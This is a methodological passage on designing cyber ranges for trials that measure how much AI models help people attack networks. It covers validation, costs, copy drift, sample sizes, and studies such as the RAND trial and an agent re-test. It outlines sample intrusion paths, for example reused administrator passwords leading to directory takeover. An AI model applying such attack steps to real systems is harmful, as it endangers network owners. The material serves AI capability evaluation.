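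The most useful result for anyone building a range, by whatever method, is that a network can start properly and still have no working attack path. Nearly all the networks started properly, including those with components joined at random, but most of the random ones had no working attack path. With the best method, 190 of the 200 networks passed the start-up checks, but an agent could complete the attack in only 120. A builder who checked only that every machine was on and every service responded would have accepted 70 networks with no demonstrated solution. One cause is an exploit that needs the victim to connect back to the attacker. It works when tested alone but fails when an internal firewall blocks the connection.

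An independent audit of 150 accepted ranges found that the flaw still behaved as it originally had in 146, and that the recorded needs and abilities were correct in 142. An error rate of about one in twenty is tolerable in a collection of 1,148 ranges but more worrying in a trial that uses one range for everybody, so researchers who take a range from such a collection should check it by hand.

### Why one successful run is not enough

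When an agent or a tester completes the planted path, the run proves that at least one path exists, but not that it is the only one, because the run doesn't test for others. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their validated ranges. A failed run proves even less, because a different model might succeed. When they gave 150 rejected candidates to a different model, it completed 12.

Suppose the builder of the insurance firm's network made every Windows machine from one template and forgot to give each its own administrator password. The scripted solution would still work, since it never uses that password. But a participant who recovered the password from the sales laptop could take over the directory server without the wiki page or the handover note. The researchers would think they were measuring whether a model helps people connect those two clues, when some participants had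 skipped both.

Testers who haven't seen the solution can look for such shortcuts, but a small group will miss many of them. If one person in ten would find a given shortcut, at least one of five testers has a 41% chance of finding it ($1-0.9^5$). Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 testers. In a trial with 50 people in each arm, about ten participants would find the shortcut.

AI agents can supply more attempts. At Incalmo's upper price of 15 dollars a run, 29 runs would cost 435 dollars. But agents don't necessarily look where people look, and several runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so 29 agents are worth fewer than 29 people. Sending the range to a commercial model also reveals it to the model's provider. Under a British government requirement reproduced by Stotles, suppliers must not test the task details on any model with logging.

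A sharper test is to close one planted weakness at a time and let the testers try again. If they still reach the objective, they have found a second route. The researchers can then either close that route or accept it and add a way to record it. Rerunning the scripted solution isn't enough, because it will stop at the closed weakness whether or not another route exists.

Under the same government requirement, every task needs a solver (a worked solution that shows the task is possible), an automatic grader and human baselines. Researchers should test the grader on correct solutions and on near misses, such as the wrong accounts file or half of the right one. They should also start every copy of the range at once, because a solution that works on one copy running alone may time out when 20 copies, or 800 machines, share the same disks.

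### Whether a generated range can tell a coherent story

Ghanem criticised range generators for rarely producing a coherent story. RangeFactory is newer than his talk and much more capable than those generators, but his objection still applies. RangeFactory connects machines through the six types of ability, which don't include understanding a document. In the insurance firm, the wiki page and the handover note give the attacker a new ability only when combined, so nothing in a system that tracks tested abilities would lead it to add them.

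Many real intrusions, however, follow a fairly simple sequence of steps. At Equifax, the attackers exploited a known flaw, found a file of passwords and used them on the databases. MHBench's generator could plausibly produce that sequence. A generated range can therefore be realistic from one step to the next, but it mostly leaves out the slow work of reading what employees have written and deciding which of it matters. If a model helps beginners mainly with that work, a trial on a generated range will not measure that benefit.

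The published version of RangeFactory is also limited to Linux containers and chains of exactly three steps, with no Windows domains or branching paths. Its great strength is the number of ranges it can produce, which a trial with people hardly needs, since twenty participants with 16 hours each will attack one network, or perhaps two.

The objection therefore seems right for uplift trials, at least for the attack path. Generation is better suited to the surroundings, such as decoys, user accounts and ordinary files. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly holds that AI agents can speed up range building but don't replace expert design. One system it covers, ARCeR, creates and deploys a range from a plain-language description. A language model could presumably write the wiki pages too, but somebody would still have to check that the account named on the page exists on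 the jobs server.

### A cost model

The cost of a range for one trial is roughly

$C = D + V + (N \times H \times T \times p) + L + S + G + R$

where $D$ is the labour of design and building and $V$ the labour of testing. The term in brackets is the machine bill, for $N$ participants with $H$ hosts each, running for $T$ hours at a price of $p$ per machine-hour. The remaining terms are software licences ($L$), support staff during the trial ($S$), storage ($G$) and rebuilds of broken copies ($R$). *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a scheme for rating ranges, has a similar list, and it adds the number of machines that fit on one server, which affects $p$.

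An experiment with 20 people, each using 40 machines for 16 hours, takes $20 \times 40 \times 16$, or 12,800 machine-hours. At an illustrative 10 cents per machine-hour, the machines cost 1,280 dollars. A group of 20 is realistic, since the first two GAMBiT experiments, which Beltz and colleagues describe, had 19 and 20 participants.

Ten cents is a little low if every host is a separate cloud machine. Decyphertek's *Proxmox VE*, a software vendor's guide, lists prices on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 16.8 cents an hour for a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory to 50.4 cents for one with 64. At those rates the 12,800 hours would cost between about 2,150 and 6,450 dollars. But all the listed machines support nested virtualisation, so each can hold several hosts. Three of the largest have enough memory for 40 hosts of 4 gigabytes each, which would reduce the total to about 480 dollars. The hosts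 might be slow, and nesting led AISI to switch off some Windows protections in Zero Energy.

The labour figures in the next table are assumptions. They cover 600 hours for design and building, 200 for testing, and two support staff in each of four sessions with five participants, all at $100 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Design and building | 600 hours | 60,000 |
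| Testing | 200 hours | 20,000 |
| Support during the trial | 128 hours | 12,800 |
| Machines | 12,800 machine-hours at 10 cents | 1,280 |
| Storage | 2.1 terabytes for a year, at 5 cents per gigabyte a month | 1,260 |
| Rebuilds | One hour for each participant's 40 machines | 80 |
| Total, before licences | | 95,420 |

The storage figure is based on the size of the data from the second GAMBiT experiment. Licences could cost almost nothing if the builders use open-source software and time-limited evaluation copies of Windows, or a substantial sum if they use commercial monitoring products. Payments to participants would be an additional cost, but of the trial rather than the range.

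Labour makes up 97% of this total, and it would remain the larger cost unless the assumptions were badly wrong. If design and testing took only a quarter of the time and the machines cost 50.4 cents an hour, labour would still cost about five times as much as the machines. At the assumed rate, the 1,280 dollars spent on machines would buy less than 13 hours of an engineer's time, which is not enough to design, build and test a 40-machine company. Once a good range exists, enlarging the trial adds only 64 dollars per participant to the machine bill.

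The same pattern appears in Peng and colleagues' evaluation on simpler targets. They spent a little over $2,500 on model use, while more than 15 people took over four months to review the logs. They report that a comprehensive professional penetration test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses) typically costs $2,500 to $50,000. Having outsiders test the range once could therefore cost more than running it for the whole trial.

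Extra hosts also add labour costs. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged their networks from about 7 visible machines to about 50, the success rate of the best model, Kimi K3, fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, although by their cautious margin of error there may have been no effect. Its median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes. If people slow down similarly, adding decoys to a range raises the cost of participants' time much more than the cost of machines.

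### Public figures

Government procurement notices give the best evidence of what ranges cost. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's register of contracts, records an award of £999,600 for "Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks". It gives only the total, so the price per range can't be calculated, but even if the contract bought ten ranges, each would have cost about £100,000.

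That contract ran for only seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. At an assumed £1,000 a day for each consultant, the money would have paid about 30 people to work full time, which seems too many for the job. The price may include scenarios that the supplier already had, or the value may be a ceiling that the government didn't expect to reach.

Contracts Finder lists a second award that is easier to interpret, £590,500 for range scenarios on critical national infrastructure from 2 January to 30 June 2025. At the same daily rate, this would pay for about five people for six months, a plausible team for building and testing a few complicated networks. If that reading is right, the table's 800 hours of design and testing are somewhat low for a range of AISI's quality.

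Other public figures are hard to find. No public grant budget appears to itemise the cost of an enterprise range for an uplift trial, and SpecterOps doesn't advertise its prices. RangeFactory's figure of 26 minutes per range excludes one-time human work, such as defining the types of ability and choosing the network designs, and Jiang and colleagues didn't record how many hours that work took.

Machine costs are easier to look up, but they stay small only if somebody switches the machines off when they aren't in use. The first GAMBiT experiment ran from 23 July to 14 September 2024. If all 19 participants' networks, each with about 40 machines, had stayed on for those 54 days, they would have used nearly a million machine-hours. At 10 cents per machine-hour, that would have cost about 98,500 dollars, slightly more than all the costs in the table combined.

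## Giving every participant the same target

Each participant in a trial attacks a separate copy of the range, so the results are comparable only if the copies are alike. They can be alike in their starting files, in how they respond to the same command during an attack, and in difficulty, meaning that people of equal skill have the same chance of reaching the objective in the time allowed.

Copies of a target can match in files, behaviour or difficulty without matching in all three. If everyone gets an exact copy of the ten-machine insurance firm but one copy runs on an overloaded physical server, its directory server may answer so slowly that logins fail. Files can also differ harmlessly, as when each copy's accounts file contains a different random code. Two copies that behave identically aren't equally difficult if one participant has heard about the handover note from someone who found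 it the day before.

Files are the easiest to verify, because a program can compute a short fingerprint (a *hash*) of each disk and compare it with the original's. Checking behaviour requires someone to attack the copy, and measuring difficulty requires many people to attempt it. Difficulty is therefore the hardest to check, but it matters most to the trial. Small chance differences are tolerable because random assignment spreads them over both arms. The serious danger is a difference that affects one arm more than the other, such as a fault that AI users trigger more often.

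### Snapshots, linked clones and rebuilds

A hypervisor takes a *snapshot* of a virtual machine by freezing the machine's virtual disk and writing all later changes to a separate file. Restoring the snapshot discards that file. If the snapshot includes the machine's memory, programs resume where they were. Otherwise the machine boots as it would after a power cut.

Restoring a snapshot resets only the machine it was taken from. If the collection machine still holds the last participant's stolen file, restoring the payments server won't remove it. Machines restored separately may also have inconsistent records. For example, the directory server may have recorded a password change that a restored laptop has lost. It is safer to snapshot all ten machines together, along with the firewall and the collection machine, and always restore them as a set.

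A *linked clone* is a new virtual machine that reads from a shared parent disk and stores only its own changes. Suppose a range has 40 machines, each with a 40-gigabyte disk, and each clone stores 2 gigabytes of changes. Twenty full copies of the range would take 32,000 gigabytes. Twenty copies made with linked clones would take 3,200 gigabytes, half for the parent disks and half for the changes stored by the 800 clones. Researchers can also delete a used clone and make a new one instead of cleaning it.

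However, every clone inherits any fault in the parent. Many cloning tools also give each new machine its own name and address, which is sensible in an office but in a range could leave the wiki page naming a server that no longer exists. Copies in separate sealed networks can safely share names and addresses. GAMBiT, the project on attackers' cognitive biases, gave every participant's range the same addresses, according to IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR1*, a cover sheet for the data from the project's first experiment.

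A *full rebuild* reinstalls every machine from code. It removes all traces of earlier participants and issues new passwords and certificates, but it takes longer and loses manual adjustments. It may also not reproduce the previous build, because code that installs the latest version of a program will install a different version once the program is updated.

Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a set of instructions for testing AI agents against a single Windows server, has this problem in a mild form. Meta specifies the exact disk images for the attacking and target machines, but then has users install the default collection of tools for Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. That collection changes over time, so somebody who follows the instructions a year later will probably end up with newer tools. Meta also recommends using each pair of machines only once, so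 that every run starts from a known good state. Linked clones make this practical for a large range too.

Combining these methods seems best for a trial with people. Researchers can build the range from code, make and record any manual changes, test the result and freeze it as the baseline image. Every participant then gets new linked clones of that image, and the researchers keep the code in case they have to replace the image.

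### How identical copies drift apart

Copies of one image can still behave differently by the time participants use them. In the table, a *ticket* is a time-limited proof of identity that a directory server issues after a login.

| Source of drift | Mechanism | What the participant may see |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | A machine restored with its memory can resume at the old time, and Windows directory logins normally fail if clocks differ by more than five minutes | A correct password doesn't work |
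| Tickets and certificates | They expire on a fixed date, whatever the state of the disk | A saved login fails, or the wiki refuses connections |
| Machine passwords | Windows computers normally change the password they share with the directory every 30 days, and restoring only one side leaves a mismatch | Nobody can log in to one computer with a staff account |
| Locked accounts | Too many wrong guesses make the directory block an account | The planted password stops working |
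| Trial licences | Windows Server starts shutting itself down after the evaluation period | A host disappears about once an hour |
| Automatic updates | A patch closes the planted flaw | An exploit that worked last week fails |
| Overloaded hardware | Copies compete for the same processors and disks | Logins and exploits time out |
| Crashed services | A failed exploit corrupts a program's memory and stops it | The way in vanishes |
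| An earlier attacker's traces | An incomplete reset leaves files, accounts or open access behind | Part of the work is already done |

Several of these faults appear only after weeks, so a range can pass every test at the start of a trial and fail before the end. The three GAMBiT experiments spanned 246 days. Evaluation copies of Windows Server expire after 180 days, so a range built on them just before the first experiment would have started failing before the third unless somebody renewed the copies.

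Locked accounts and crashed services are especially worrying because participants cause them. If a model recommends trying hundreds of passwords, the AI arm will lock more accounts. If AI agents scan the network at full speed, they may also slow every copy on the same physical server, including those of control participants. Researchers can limit this by capping each copy's share of the hardware and spreading both arms evenly over the servers.

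An exploit may be unreliable even when the target hasn't drifted. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on whether fake machines and warnings of deception hinder professional attackers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports a later analysis of the experiment's screen recordings, which included a search for messages about one famous Windows flaw. Among 34 people who faced no deception, the search found 235 success messages and 1,121 failure messages.

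Messages aren't the same as attempts, and many failures probably came from targeting machines without the flaw. But if an exploit fails half the time on a vulnerable machine, two participants can take the same steps in identical copies of the network and get different results. A permission that was set too loosely behaves more predictably, so it is a better choice for a step that every participant must pass.

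### Traces of an earlier attacker

RAND, which ran the randomised trial for AISI, later gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues observed one model exploiting progress another model had already made, which saved it time and money. They present this as a danger for real organisations that only partly repair a system after a break-in. In an experiment, this behaviour means the second attacker didn't get the original target.

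An earlier participant might leave an extra administrator account on the insurance firm's jobs server. The next participant could use it without finding the handover note or noticing the careless permission. They would appear to have finished several stages very quickly, so any estimate of how long the attack takes would be too low.

These traces probably wouldn't help both arms equally. A model that reads every line of a long list of accounts may spot the odd one, while a beginner working alone misses it. The difference would look like uplift in attacking a company, when the model had instead helped someone find another person's work.

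A reset therefore has to include the *start box*, the standard attacker machine each participant works from. Its command history and saved notes could reveal the whole solution to the next participant. The AI arm also needs a new model account for each person, because some chatbots retain information from earlier conversations.

### GAMBiT

GAMBiT is probably the best public example of giving skilled attackers identical corporate networks. Each of its three experiments had 19 or 20 participants, who worked for two eight-hour days. Beltz and colleagues cloned each participant's 40-machine network from one baseline. Each network had finance, sales, developer and outward-facing segments and ran email, file sharing, web and directory services. Scripts generated staff traffic.

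Everyone started on a Kali Linux machine with the same selection of tools. The objectives in the briefing were to get into the network, expand access, identify valuable machines and remove sensitive files. Participants chose their own methods, and the organisers updated the objectives every four hours. Some subnets were off limits because they held the systems that ran the range, and monitoring software logged anyone who touched them.

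With participants' consent, the researchers recorded keystrokes, clipboard text, command histories and network traffic, and an intrusion detection program flagged suspicious connections. Participants also kept notes and completed hourly and end-of-day questionnaires. The researchers collected keystrokes and command histories only from the start box and observed the other hosts through their network traffic. If a service on an inner host crashed, the traffic would show failed connections but might not reveal the cause.

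The project studied *triggers*, planted items meant to provoke biased decisions. Examples include useless files with memorable names and ordinary accounts whose names suggest administrator rights. Other things besides the triggers also changed between experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July to September 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | February to March 2025 |
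| Triggers | Present | Removed | Returned in a more targeted form |
| Hourly questions | Attack techniques | Techniques, reasoning and mood | Techniques, reasoning and mood |
| Recording | Traffic and start box | More points for capturing traffic | More detection rules, and sensors that classified actions as rational or biased |

Beltz and colleagues describe the second experiment as the control condition. If its participants did better than those in the first, the removal of the triggers could be the reason, but so could the new hourly questions, which might have made people reconsider a bad plan. The second group might also have been more skilled. With only 20 people in each group and about half of them succeeding, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates would extend about 31 percentage points either way.

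It is even unclear whether the second experiment had triggers. Beltz and colleagues state that they removed all of them, but elsewhere in the paper they describe improving the placement of triggers for that experiment and recording when participants encountered them. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2*, the cover sheet for the second experiment, describes a range with seven triggers, but the same sentence appears on the first experiment's sheet and may have been copied by mistake. The second sheet also drops the hypothesis about triggers and keeps only the one about skill. Removal therefore seems more likely, but readers should not have to infer which version of the target participants attacked.

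A trial that ran the control arm in July and the AI arm in November would have the same weakness. Randomly assigning people to arms within each session avoids it, because anything that changes over the months then affects both arms.

GAMBiT is still a useful example of range design. Participants get sixteen hours with a private clone, which is enough time for a real intrusion, and IARPA reports that more skilled participants made more progress. If experts had done no better than everyone else, there would be little reason to expect the range to detect help from an AI model.

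### Standardising the people and the room

The Tularosa study controlled the environment more tightly. Over 17 sessions, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues studied 139 professional *red teamers*, who attack networks with their owners' permission. The four conditions varied whether decoys were present and whether participants were warned about deception. Everyone in a given condition attacked an identical copy of a network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. The networks with decoys also had 50 fake machines, but were otherwise as similar to the others as the designers could make them.

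Each copy had its own time server, which kept the clocks synchronised and was off limits to participants. The attack laptops had no internet connection, but each had a 65-gigabyte store of extra software, so participants could install new tools without getting different versions on different days. Participants could request publicly available tools in advance, and the organisers supplied them to everybody. A second laptop provided internet access for research.

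The organisers also standardised the help that participants received. The same supervisors worked throughout the study and read instructions and answers from a script. They controlled the length of the task and the lunch break, and told people not to discuss the task. An AI trial needs similar controls, because a supervisor who explains an error message to a control participant is giving them some of the help that the other group gets from the model.

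This control made the work less realistic. Most participants usually worked in groups of two or three, but in the experiment they worked alone and couldn't bring proprietary tools. They rated the supplied tools 3.51 out of 5 on average, which suggests the selection was acceptable but not ideal.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran sessions of up to ten people and tried to give everyone in a session the same condition, so that warned participants wouldn't influence the others. With this design, a problem in one session can remove people mainly from one condition. They excluded all ten people in a session that started late and had less time for the task. They also excluded the five people in the first session because of data-collection problems, and one person who didn't meet the selection criteria, which left 123 participants.

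A trial of cyber range training at two European universities avoided this problem. *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the teaching software for an exercise in investigating security alerts. The exercise was defensive, and nobody attacked the machines. Students drew lots on arrival to decide which of two classrooms they went to, so both arms could take part on the same day without seeing each other's version.

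The researchers analysed results from 144 of the 157 students who took part. Both groups had the same 16 tasks, a 90-minute limit and the same recorded data from two days of real network activity. Because the data was a fixed recording, one student's work couldn't damage the next student's target. That isn't guaranteed on an attack range, where participants have to change the machines to succeed.

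The control group's room had an experienced analyst who answered questions about the exercise, while staff in the other group's room helped only with technical problems. This difference was deliberate, because the new software was meant to replace the analyst. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of replacing the software and the analyst. In an uplift trial, the same arrangement would compare an AI model with a human expert, and a result near zero could mean that both were very helpful.

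### What broken ranges do to the estimate

Suppose the true success rates are 50% in the AI arm and 30% in the control arm, an uplift of 20 points. Let $b_A$ and $b_C$ be the shares of broken ranges in the two arms, and $p_A$ and $p_C$ the true success rates. If nobody can succeed in a broken range, and breakage has nothing to do with who would have succeeded, the trial will on average show an uplift of

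$(1-b_A)p_A-(1-b_C)p_C$

The table applies this formula and then changes its assumptions.

| Situation | AI arm | Control arm | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broken ranges | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 10% break in both arms | 45% | 27% | 18 points |
| 15% break in the AI arm, 5% in the control arm | 42.5% | 28.5% | 14 points |
| The same 15% and 5%, but all those affected would have succeeded | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
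| An earlier attacker's traces guarantee success in 10% of ranges in both arms | 55% | 37% | 18 points |

If ranges break equally often in both arms, the measured uplift shrinks because the AI arm has more successes to lose. Traces that guarantee success shrink it by the same amount, because participants in those ranges succeed with or without the model.

Breakage harms a trial more when it happens more often in one arm than in the other. By the standard approximation, a trial needs about 90 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point uplift, and about 180 to detect one of 14 points. If AI users break the range more often, the measured uplift could shrink enough to double the number of participants needed, or to make a trial of ordinary size miss a real effect.

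Dropping everyone whose range broke restores the true success rates of 50% and 30% if breakage is unrelated to success. But people who get far into a network have more opportunities to crash something, so the affected participants may be those who were about to succeed. In the fourth row of the table, dropping them leaves success rates of about 41% and 26%, an uplift of 15 points, still well below the true 20.

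The right response to a fault also depends on its cause. A failed disk in the researchers' server has nothing to do with the model. But if the model recommends a crude exploit that crashes the jobs server, the same thing could happen at a real firm, and the attacker would lose the way in. Giving that participant a new range would make the model look better than it is. The fairest response is to handle the crash as the firm would. If the firm's jobs server would restart automatically after ten minutes, the one in every copy of the range should too.

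Faults in the recording equipment can distort results too. In the Regensburg trial, Glas and colleagues lost the completion times of five students in the control group, which used the old software. The remaining students averaged 64.9 minutes with the new software and 73.4 with the old, a difference of 8.5 minutes. If the missing five had averaged 50 minutes, the difference would have been about 6 minutes, and if they had averaged 90, about 10. Students using the new software would still have been faster in both cases, but the size of the effect is less certain.

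In the Tularosa data, experts removed sixteen more people from a comparison of keystroke counts because recording errors had left them with very few keystrokes. This was risky because a low count could also mean that the person had given up, which the comparison was meant to detect. Independent evidence of a fault, such as a gap in the recorder's log, is a better reason for exclusion than an unusually low result.

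### A checking procedure

The most direct check before a session is to run the scripted solution on every copy, called an automated solve. Testing only a sample would miss isolated faults. If each copy has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one of 20 is broken is 64% ($1-0.95^{20}$).

The script leaves traces, however, including logins, marker files and perhaps a stolen accounts file, so researchers have to delete that set of clones after it finishes and create a new one in the same place. They can then run less intrusive checks that the machines are on, the clocks are in sync and the accounts are unlocked. The scripted solve shows that the image and the hardware can support the attack, and the later checks catch most faults in the new clones.

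During the session, a monitoring program can repeat these checks every few minutes. It should test whether each service works, perhaps by logging in with a test account, because a machine can still answer a ping after its file-sharing program has crashed. It should also check every host in the same way. If it checked only the machines on the attack path, an observant participant could find the path by watching the traffic.

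When something fails, the person who decides what to do shouldn't know which arm the participant is in or how far they have got. Supervisors in the room will usually know, so they can pass the problem to a technician elsewhere who sees only the health log and a participant number. The technician then follows a rule written before the trial, which might be:

- If the researchers' equipment fails, stop the participant's clock, repair the fault and add the lost minutes to the end of the session.
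- If the repair takes more than 15 minutes, restore the whole range from its last hourly snapshot and give back the time since then.
- If the participant's own action stops a service, let it restart on the schedule that applies to every copy.
- Keep everybody in the main analysis, and report a second analysis without those who lost more than an hour.

Restoring a snapshot never puts participants back in exactly the same position, because they remember what they learned after it was taken. The model also still has the conversation history, and may act as if it controls a machine when the restore has undone that access. Supervisors should therefore tell participants in both arms the exact time to which the range was restored, and let those in the AI arm tell the model.

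Finally, researchers should publish a version record that gives the hash of the baseline image, the version of the code that built it, every later change with its date, and which participants used which version. It should also list each fault and restart by arm. GAMBiT's data includes network diagrams, lists of services, trigger status and known anomalies, which is more than most projects provide. A dated record for each range would show whether the second experiment had triggers. Researchers can keep the image private and still prove later which one they used, because publishing a hash doesn't reveal the solution.

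### Two ranges for one person

In some trials, each person may attack one range with the model and another without it. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill, which is valuable when skilled participants are scarce. But participants who attacked the same range twice would remember details such as the handover note, so the second range has to be a variant that is equally difficult but has a different solution.

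A variant of the insurance firm might be an accountancy practice with new names, addresses and passwords. The clue about the overnight job could be in an email instead of on a wiki page, and the password in a spreadsheet instead of a handover note. The number of boundaries, the types of weakness and the number of decoys would stay the same. Changing only the names isn't enough, because participants would still know to go straight to the shared folder. But every deeper change could make the variant easier or harder.

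Showing that two variants are equally difficult takes a lot of people. If about 40% succeed on each, researchers would need roughly 185 testers per variant to estimate the difference to within 10 percentage points. Few trials could recruit that many, so balancing the order is more practical. A quarter of participants attack the insurance firm with the model and then the accountancy practice without it. Each of the other three quarters takes one of the remaining combinations of order and range.

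Suppose the accountancy practice is 10 points harder. If everyone attacked the insurance firm without the model and then the accountancy practice with it, a true uplift of 20 points would look like 10. With balanced groups, half of the attempts in each condition are on the harder range, so the difference cancels out on average. Any general improvement as participants gain experience cancels out too.

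Balancing can't remove an effect of the model that lasts into the second attempt. Somebody who has watched a model search a network for passwords may do the same thing unaided the next day, which raises the success rate without the model and hides some of the uplift. Tularosa's participants attacked a new variation of the network on the second day, and the researchers wanted to know whether the effects of decoys and warnings would persist after the decoys and warnings were gone. In an uplift trial, researchers can keep such lasting effects out of the main result by basing it on first attempts, when nobody has yet worked in the other condition, and using second attempts only as supporting evidence.

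## Choosing a difficulty at which AI help can show

Even perfectly matched copies of a range can't show uplift if the range is too hard or too easy. If nobody in either arm removes the accounts file from the insurance firm, there is a *floor effect*, and the measured uplift is zero even if the AI arm got much further into the network. Measured uplift is also zero when everybody gets the file, which is called a *ceiling effect*, although the model may have saved the AI arm hours of work.

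If the result is at the floor, with all 50 people in each arm failing, researchers still learn that people like these rarely reach that objective, with or without the model. But the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −7 to +7 points, and the final score doesn't measure help with the earlier stages.

### How difficulty affects the number of participants

Suppose that 30% of the control arm would reach the objective, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 48% in the AI arm. They usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real. With success rates $p_C$ in the control arm and $p_A$ in the AI arm, the number of people needed in each arm is about

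$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\dfrac{p_C(1-p_C)+p_A(1-p_A)}{(p_A-p_C)^2}$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the fraction is 0.4596 divided by 0.0324, and multiplying it by 7.84 gives about 111 people per arm, or 222 in total. (A common variant of the formula gives 114.)

The same AI help is harder to detect when the range is too easy or too hard. The *odds* of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Raising the chance of success from 30% to 48% multiplies the odds by about 2.15. The next table assumes that AI help multiplies the odds by that factor at every difficulty.

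| Control arm succeeds | AI arm succeeds | Uplift in points | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.1 | 1,890 |
| 5% | 10.2% | 5.2 | 406 |
| 30% | 48% | 18 | 111 |
| 50% | 68.3% | 18.3 | 109 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 | 216 |
| 95% | 97.6% | 2.6 | 813 |

Real models won't follow this rule exactly, and the formula is rough at the extremes. Still, few trials could recruit as many participants as the top or bottom row requires, so a trial under those conditions would probably find no significant uplift even from a model that more than doubles the odds.

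The control arm's success rate can be near zero if the AI arm's is well above it. If 2% of participants succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, even a small trial will detect the difference. But researchers don't know beforehand how much the model will help, so a very hard range risks missing a smaller effect.

### The RAND trial

The randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI had both the floor problem and the sample-size problem. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result for the AI arm doesn't describe any single model. Participants had eight hours, and those with AI used the models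 as chatbots.

The challenges included three end-to-end attack chains. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates of uplift in completing a chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could provide very little evidence of how much the models helped.

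It's unclear from RAND's summaries whether a chain crossed several networked hosts or stayed on separate machines. The term "network operations" suggests some work between machines, but Sperisen and colleagues call the same targets capture-the-flag challenges, which often involve only one machine. The trial is therefore evidence of how much 2025 chatbots helped people with hacking tasks, but not clearly of how much they helped with lateral movement.

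The trial was also small for the effects it was meant to detect. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. With success rates near 30% and 48%, groups of that size give a confidence interval for the difference of about −3 to +39 points. If the true uplift were 18 points, the trial would have had a 38% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimate for novices may reflect *skill-levelling*, in which AI narrows the gap by helping less skilled people more. A ceiling on technical participants' scores could produce the same pattern. If 90% of them could finish the easiest chain unaided, multiplying their odds by 2.15 would take them to 95%, a rise of 5 points. The same multiplication takes novices from 30% to 48%, a rise of 18 points. The completion rates in each group would help to separate these explanations,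 but the difference could also be due to chance. Confirming a 13-point difference between two uplifts would take about 430 people in each of the four groups.

A commercial contest produced the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports an analysis by Hack The Box, a security training company, of 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained substantially, and less skilled teams did worse. Nothing suggests that the company assigned AI to teams at random, so the teams with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. But difficulty alone could explain why the two findings differ, since experts can gain more on a hard challenge, where novices fail even with help, and novices can gain more on an easy one, where experts already score near the maximum.

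The intermediate scores in the RAND trial were more informative than the completions. AI access helped novices most on the first questions in the attack chains, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Recording only whether people finished would have missed this uplift on the harder chains.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These estimates were also not significant, and they leave out everyone who failed, so they can mislead in the same way as comparing only the people who reached a given stage.

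### The re-test and the shelf life of a range

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a model runs commands itself instead of only advising a person. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total model cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when processes stopped responding. At least one model built on progress that another had left behind.

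The re-test reflects what was available in April 2026, about three months after the last participant finished. By then, challenges that almost no one with a chatbot had solved took an agent less than an hour. Better models may be one reason. Another may be the switch from a chatbot to an agent, which doesn't need a person to copy commands, type them correctly and report the errors. RAND didn't test the older models as agents or the newer ones as chatbots, so the re-test can't show how much each change contributed.

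AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, lasted an even shorter time. It took five months to design, build and secure, and "was solved the first time we used it", AISI says in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had hoped to use the range for several months, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, a report on a Turkish news portal. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The range was therefore never at a difficulty where it could separate a good model from a slightly better one.

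Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two later models did much better than that trend predicted. Suppose that a range takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and that the trial takes another five, as RAND's did. At the February rate, the length of task that models could complete reliably would more than quadruple over those ten months.

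Newer models can make the range easier for the AI arm but not for the control arm, provided that the participants are equally skilled. A trial that keeps the same model throughout remains a valid measurement of that model. But the choice of difficulty goes out of date for the next model, and a government or company learns less from the result about the tools that people now use. It is therefore safer to build a range whose difficulty researchers can adjust a few weeks before the trial than to guess the right level at the design stage.

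### Agents working alone and people with help

Researchers ran the re-test, so it does not show that novices with Claude Code would finish every challenge. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone able to install the program could now do so, which is plausible, but the researchers could recognise a stalled process and knew that the challenges had solutions. A novice might interrupt an agent that was making progress, or accept its claim to have finished when it had not.

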